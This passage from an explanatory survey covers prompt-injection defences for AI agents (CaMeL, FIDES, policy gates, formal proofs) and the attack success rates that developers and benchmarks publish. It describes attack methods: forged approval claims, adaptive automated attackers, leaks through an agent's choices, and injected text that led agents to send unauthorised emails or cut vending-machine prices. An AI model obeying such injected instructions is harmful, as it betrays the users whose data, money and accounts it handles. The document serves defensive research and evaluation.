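CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a plan with this kind of tracking. The planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python before it reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks the tags before every tool call. In the example, a rule might forbid sending bank statements to any address that came from an invoice. The interpreter would block such an email even if Maria's own request had led to it.

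Python makes some of these limits harder to guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as error handling can change a program's course in ways that are hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language designed for security.

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in computer security. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to an agent called FIDES, which can choose its steps as it goes. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

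readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Maria and Dana may read the invoice, and Maria and the finance director may read the bank statements, only Maria may read a text based on both. FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. Any decision to take an action with consequences must be based on trusted data, and everyone who will receive a piece of data must be allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an agent that read the invoice directly could not send any email afterwards, because its whole conversation would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with variable names, as in the dual-model pattern, and leaves trusted values visible to the planning model.

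Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the invoice. If Maria wants Dana to get an email only when the invoice is overdue, FIDES can have an isolated model check and reveal only a yes or no to the planning model. A rule can allow this because the answer carries at most one bit of information. An attacker can still cause an unnecessary email to Dana, but cannot choose another recipient. This size limit applies to what leaves the document rather than to what an attacker puts into it. A choice among eight options would carry up to three bits, and every option would have to be acceptable even if the attacker picked it.

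### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks without the FIDES rules and none when the rules were enforced. FIDES carried out 21 when it only hid untrusted values, and none when it also enforced the rules. The rules therefore provided the security, and hiding values mainly restored some of the ability that the rules had taken away.

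| Tasks | Completed by ordinary agent, no rules | Completed by ordinary agent, with rules | Completed by FIDES, with rules | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The middle columns show results with no attack. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of its failures were intended; several banking tasks, for example, involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the rules exist to prevent. The tests did not include yes-or-no answers, which might have let FIDES complete some of these tasks.

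Labels can also become too restrictive over time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how long chains of processing can leave every piece of data labelled as coming from every source, so the labels no longer help separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

Standard attacks test these defences less well on newer models. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), four recent models running with CaMeL and with ELBA, a new information-flow system, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests, even when neither system enforced its rules. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by forcing the part of ELBA that read an injection to obey it, in 735 cases per model.

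| Model | Attacks stopped, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Attacks stopped, with rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 71.2% | 100% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 75.8% | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 67.2% | 100% | 40.0% |

This is a more useful test of a limit on consequences than another round of attack texts, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the text was. The rules prevented the agents from completing between a quarter and a half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. With the rules in force and no attack, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

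There is still little evidence of how well these limits work against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested one defence outside the model, and attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted and 2.6% after. By contrast, most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once attackers adapted. The out-of-band test was small, however, and did not include CaMeL.

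### A gate in front of one dangerous action

A developer can also leave the agent free to read and plan, and have software check only its most dangerous actions. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with several others on agents that help run computer networks. The agent read a ticket, log or chat message and proposed one tool call. The most dangerous tool changed a network device's configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios contained blunt instructions, and the other half made plausible false claims, such as an emergency or a manager's approval. Three small open models faced each scenario, for a total of 240 cases.

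| Defence | Unsafe actions, blunt attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 72.7% | 100% |
| Marking untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 77.5% | – |
| Second model pass | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 84.6% | – |
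| Blocking every configuration change | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

The policy gate looks up the change in a separate record that the attacker cannot edit. It allows the change only if the record shows an approval and a current maintenance period, and matches the tool, device and exact change. Even a long, convincing claim of approval in a ticket has no effect on the gate.

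Blocking every configuration change did almost as well except in the last column, which covers 30 cases where the change was legitimate. It also did not stop requests for a map of the internal network, which caused all of its remaining unsafe actions. Shayoni and colleagues did not test marking or the second model pass on approved changes, so those defences may have blocked some legitimate work too.

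The gate had no failures in 240 cases, partly because of the design. None of the attacks came with a matching approval record, so a correctly written gate could not have allowed the changes they were meant to cause. For similar attacks, the statistical upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%. In a separate check, the gate allowed 10 valid requests and blocked 90 in which one or more details were wrong. The guarantee would fail if an attacker could alter the approval record. The study did not test agents that take several steps.

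### What a proof can rule out

"No unauthorised action" is hard to define for an agent that is supposed to react to what it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security by comparison with a reference agent that has the same plan and software checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to tell apart two possible values of the user's private data only when some input, possibly a different one, would also distinguish them through the reference agent.

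The definition allows disclosures that the user intended. If Maria has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request would not. An injection that also obtains a password reset code reveals more, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, software that removes certain tools from an agent the first time the agent reads untrusted content. If the fence removes every tool an injection could call and never restores any of them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan and whatever the untrusted content contains. The theorem doesn't depend on the injection's size. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data, and that the attacker sees the messages the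 agent sends but not exactly when it sends them. The proof checker Isabelle verified the theorem and the results for 25 small example agents.

Several of these examples show how a sensible-looking defence can fail:

- A fence that goes up just after the agent reads an email leaves a gap in which an injection can act.
- If the user approves the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval before the planned email goes out. Approving the exact email prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.
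- Tags like CaMeL's can stop private text from reaching the attacker and still leak information through the agent's choices. If a plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the second model's answer, both messages are harmless in themselves, but an injection can make the choice depend on the user's private notes.

Dongol has not yet analysed CaMeL's stricter mode, which is intended to close the last of these gaps. The example that used tags was secure against every injection because it refused to send any reply, including the one the user wanted. An agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure by this definition, so developers need to measure task completion separately.

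Costa and colleagues accept the same gap in FIDES. Its proof covers private data the agent copies into a message, but not what an attacker might infer from the order or choice of the agent's actions. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be efficient, so developers should not assume they reveal only an occasional bit.

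The comparison can also allow too much. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a secret number is right. For any two numbers, some guess would tell them apart, so the definition allows an injection that reveals the whole number at once. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out.

His proofs cover only leaks, so they do not apply to an injection that makes an agent delete a file or pay the wrong person without revealing anything. They also exclude agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, as in the ordinary agent loop, because there is no fixed plan to compare such an agent with.

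### What an attacker can still do

With a plan or information-flow rules, the added sentence in Maria's invoice cannot cause the bank statements to go to a stranger. It can still change the amount that Dana reads, because the email goes to the right person, through a permitted tool, and contains only data that Dana may see. A stricter rule could keep all untrusted values out of the email, but then the agent could not do its job. Checking the amount requires a source that the attacker does not control.

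Summaries have the same problem. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause an isolated model to produce an empty summary without breaking any rule. AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules in force, but the researchers reclassified all three after checking them by hand. The cases they reclassified across their tests included messages that the rules permitted and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. Reclassifying these cases is reasonable for judging whether the rules worked, but a user who received a false answer might still consider the attack successful.

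Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads are a bigger obstacle. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues count many more in banking and Slack, probably because they use a broader definition. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require this, for example because a shop's checkout page requires the agent to log in first. The table shows results for three defences that restrict an agent's actions.

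| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed with no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent (changing tool permissions) | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT (plan with later revisions) | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program was fully written before the agent saw the login page. The comparison is severe in that Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out a common way to continue after a refusal. Some of these researchers also helped develop DRIFT, which did best of the three defenses.

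CaMeL has performed better in other tests. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it lowered attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly generated cases and completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Many developers would choose PromptArmor based on these figures. However, its attack success rate could rise against an attacker who adapts to it, whereas CaMeL's rules do not depend on recognising an attack.

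### Whether injections can ever be eliminated

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. Suppose the builder's email says that Maria's manager has approved sending the contract to the builder's new lawyer. This is a claim about the world, and the right action depends on whether it is true. If the agent cannot check, an honest email and a fraudulent one can give it the same information.

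Their theorem follows from this. Let p be the probability that the agent sends the contract after reading the email. If the claim is false, it makes a mistake with probability p. If the claim is true, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, by withholding a contract it should have sent. The two always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of them is therefore 50% or more, however capable the model is. Better training can't help, because the model has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

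The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends on how often such pairs of cases occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that every agent will face such a pair. A trustworthy way to check the claim removes the problem, whether by consulting the approval record in NetInjectBench or by asking Maria. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as people give agents more independence. That is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

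They also showed that false claims of authorisation work well. In 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for something like a summary, without authorising it to send anything. A second copy of the same model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails to the assistant and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most effective emails also worked without further changes in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

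This experiment tested the model's judgement, with no outside limit on its actions. Since the users had asked only for reading tasks, software that set the agent's permissions from the request could have withheld the email tool in every scenario, and none of the false claims would have mattered. The main reply to the argument is therefore that a developer may not need a model that is never deceived if the deception can't lead to serious harm. *Language-Based Agent Control* says that a correctly built system of fixed rules never misses an action that its rules forbid, even if it also blocks many legitimate ones.

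In the theorem's terms, such a system sets p to zero for the forbidden actions, so it won't take them even when a claim that would justify them is true. This matters little for an agent that summarises invoices and rarely has a good reason to write to strangers. It matters much more for an assistant that handles all of Maria's correspondence, where approvals and new instructions arrive by email every day. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to strict isolation for this reason, and CaMeL's results on AgentDyn support them. Their argument is strong against the possibility of a fully independent general assistant that never makes either mistake, but it does not weaken a guarantee that certain actions are impossible.

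Someone still has to decide which actions to forbid, and users often give permission in vague terms. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. When the user had set no explicit limit, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside emails needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Software that held every outside email for approval would have stopped GPT-5.2's remaining emails.

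## Failure rates that developers publish for deployed agents

Companies that sell agents usually combine several defences. Anthropic trains its Claude models to resist injected instructions, and many of its products add detectors called probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and safety, including how often attacks get past such defences.

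Some figures in these cards give the share of attempts that succeeded, and others give the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 1% if all ten successes came in one scenario, and 10% if each came in a different one.

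### How a browser agent went from 31.5% to zero

In spring 2026, Anthropic published higher success rates for prompt injection attacks than any other leading developer. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, professional testers attacked a browser agent in 129 scenarios, making ten attempts at each. The news site VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of the attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds an agent directly on the model does not get those safeguards.

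Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on 129 scenarios in July and used a set of 110 for its card on Fable 5.1 in September. The table covers models that reason in writing before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking.

| Model and date of the card | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
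|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, September | 2.1% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.6% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.3% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Opus 4.8's failure rate with safeguards fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July. Its rate without safeguards stayed at 31.5%, so the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the model. Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate without safeguards, although it is not Anthropic's most capable model.

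The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took an optimistic view of the July result, while noting that the zero held only with auto mode on. The September card gives a reason for more caution, because testers developed the attacks in the 110 scenarios against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. An attacker who practised against auto mode itself might do better. The zero also came from only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of what browser agents do, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could be vulnerable without one turning up in the test.

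### One model, three coding results

Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan that learns from its earlier successes and failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Opus 5 with thinking on has had three very different results.

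| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, same kind of attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The increase from 0.56% to 2.68% probably has more to do with the surrounding software than with Opus 5. When a request looks like hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older model. The September tests included this fallback for the first time, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. In July, the same kind of attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts.

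The fallback had an even larger effect on Fable 5.1. In the first September test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attacks, because the requests that did not trigger the fallback may have contained weaker ones.

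Gray Swan made the stronger attacker by training Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Some of its attacks succeeded through the fallback, but others succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Probes cut the success rate per attempt by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes would therefore help a lot against an attacker limited to one attempt, but very little against one with 200.

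Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because that attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. However, anyone can buy access to a popular commercial agent and practise on it in private.

The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs of the newest models "without thinking" when thinking was on. In tests where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, the correction raised the reported rate for Opus 5 without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%.

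Results for one setting can be a poor guide to another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. In a graphical test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 5, coding looks like the weaker setting, with an attack success rate of 90.93%, compared with 0.18% for graphical computer use. But only the coding agent faced the stronger attacker, so the graphical rate may also rise under a better attack.

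### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan also runs the closest thing to a common test for models from different companies, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. It built the benchmark with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States, using attacks from public contests like the one NIST described. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making unwanted payments. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models.

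Opus 5 had the lowest rate in July, with a 0.2% chance that one attempt would succeed and a 2.0% chance that at least one of fifteen would. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions of OpenAI's model, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen on Opus 5.

By September, the test had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rates rose to 0.4% after one attempt and 4.8% after fifteen. Fable 5.1's were 0.1% and 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whether it or the older fallback model answered.

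The gap between the Claude models and the rest is too large to dismiss, but the test conditions were not equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour the other companies. Models that were targets in the contests also do worse, because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for them. In September, Anthropic left those models out to make the comparison fairer.

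Nobody adapted these attacks to the newest models, and results from the stronger version of Shade show how much adaptation can matter. An overall rate can also hide a higher rate in one setting. With fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and never with other tools. Neither card reports results by the length of the injected text or the area of the screen it filled, so the figures don't show whether smaller insertions fail more often.

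### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The formula for repeated false alarms also gives the chance that at least one of k independent attacks succeeds, with p now the success rate per attempt:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares this formula with the published figures. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded or, for the Gray Swan tests, the reported chance of success within the given number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and are for an older Gray Swan test.

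| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
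| Opus 5, browser, July | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, July | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, graphical computer use, July | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row. Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the other gaps are much too large for that.

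The most likely reason, as with NIST's repeated attacks, is that some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success in one of ten scenarios and no chance in the other nine, the average is 5% per attempt, and the formula predicts that ten attempts at each scenario will succeed in 40% of them. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the one weak scenario and never in the rest, so the actual share is 10%.

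The same thing happens with any mixture of scenarios. If scenario i has its own chance pᵢ of success on each try, the expected share of scenarios with at least one success in k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Raising a chance from 0% to 10% increases this expression more than raising it from 50% to 60%, because an attacker with many tries would probably have succeeded at 50% anyway. Differences between scenarios can therefore only bring the total below the formula's prediction.

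In the graphical test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, always in the same one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. In the browser test, roughly 43% of attempts succeeded in the 11 scenarios where any did. The 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 matches 11 of 14 scenarios. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts at three of them.

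Attempts can also fail together because they resemble one another. If an attacker sends ten variations of one idea and the model has learned to recognise the idea, all ten will probably fail. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether attempts failed together for this reason or because the scenarios differed.

Persistence therefore adds less to a company's average risk than the formula suggests. But an attacker can look for the weak scenario, where the chance of success is much higher than average. A single text can also reach many agents, as in Anthropic's example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the same model reads all of them, a 0.1% success rate might mean that most emails fail in every inbox and an occasional one works in nearly all of them, rather than that each email works in one.

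### Why the developers' figures don't make a ranking

Anthropic's 31.5% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5, because the two companies ran different tests. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for the previous version. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%. As VentureBeat explains, OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, the links between its model and outside services. Anthropic's figure comes from professional attackers working against a browser agent.

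According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and added its results to the GPT-5.6 card in August. When GPT-Red attacked Sol, one of the model's three versions, directly through the chat, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded. When the instructions arrived in emails, web pages, files or other tool results, the average success rate was 3.77%. The other two versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol in the indirect test but much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark.

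| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's indirect test, successful attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, success within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the same three models in opposite orders. Part of the reversal could come from counting single attempts in one test and fifteen in the other. The attackers could also matter, since OpenAI had trained all three versions of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, the kind used in its own test, while Gray Swan's attacks came from people. Since the order of three closely related models changed with the test, comparisons between companies that use different tests are worth very little.

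OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second figure implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, which would be a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if the attacks were equally strong.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that succeed only if they extract sensitive information from a conversation whose contents the attacker doesn't know. This is harder than making a model misbehave in some general way, so a model would probably have a lower rate under Google's criterion than under a looser one. Google appears not to have published an injection rate for Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on one Gemini 4 model, Carbon, in its *FrontierBreach*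 benchmark, and believes no other benchmark has recorded a successful attack on it. Meta has published a rate of 1.75%, down from 17.6%, but VentureBeat points out that this rate measures Meta's separate protective software on the public AgentDojo tasks, not the resistance of a model in a product.

Even one company's failure rates can be misleading to compare when its tests change. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote at the time that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. Opus 4.8 later had a rate of 31.5% on its own, but in a different test. The earlier test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per scenario, while the later one used human attackers. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model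 is worse.

A test can also omit the route an attack takes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but it also discloses a new weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this as vulnerability to malicious instructions in text that users paste into the chat. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, so the model has less reason to distrust it than a tool result. An employee who copies a supplier's email into the chat may therefore be more exposed than one who lets the agent open the email with a tool.

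### Agents that strangers could attack

The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to make an AI assistant reveal a secret by emailing it, and about 2,000 people took part. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt prohibited it from revealing passwords, running code or sending data elsewhere because of an email's contents. Willison (2026) recounts in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. They cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and the volume of email led Google to suspend an account.

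If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the chance of success below about 0.05% per attempt, though many participants probably tried similar ideas. Anthropic measured a much higher rate, 17.8%, for the same model in its graphical test, but the conditions were very different. The participants here could only send emails, the prompt warned the model about the kind of request they would make, and only one outcome counted as a win. Willison sees the result as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded.

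Agents in ordinary use have also proved vulnerable. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user. OpenAI tested the attacker GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Ordinary software that enforced a minimum price and let customers cancel only their own orders would have prevented the last two, however easily the model could be manipulated.
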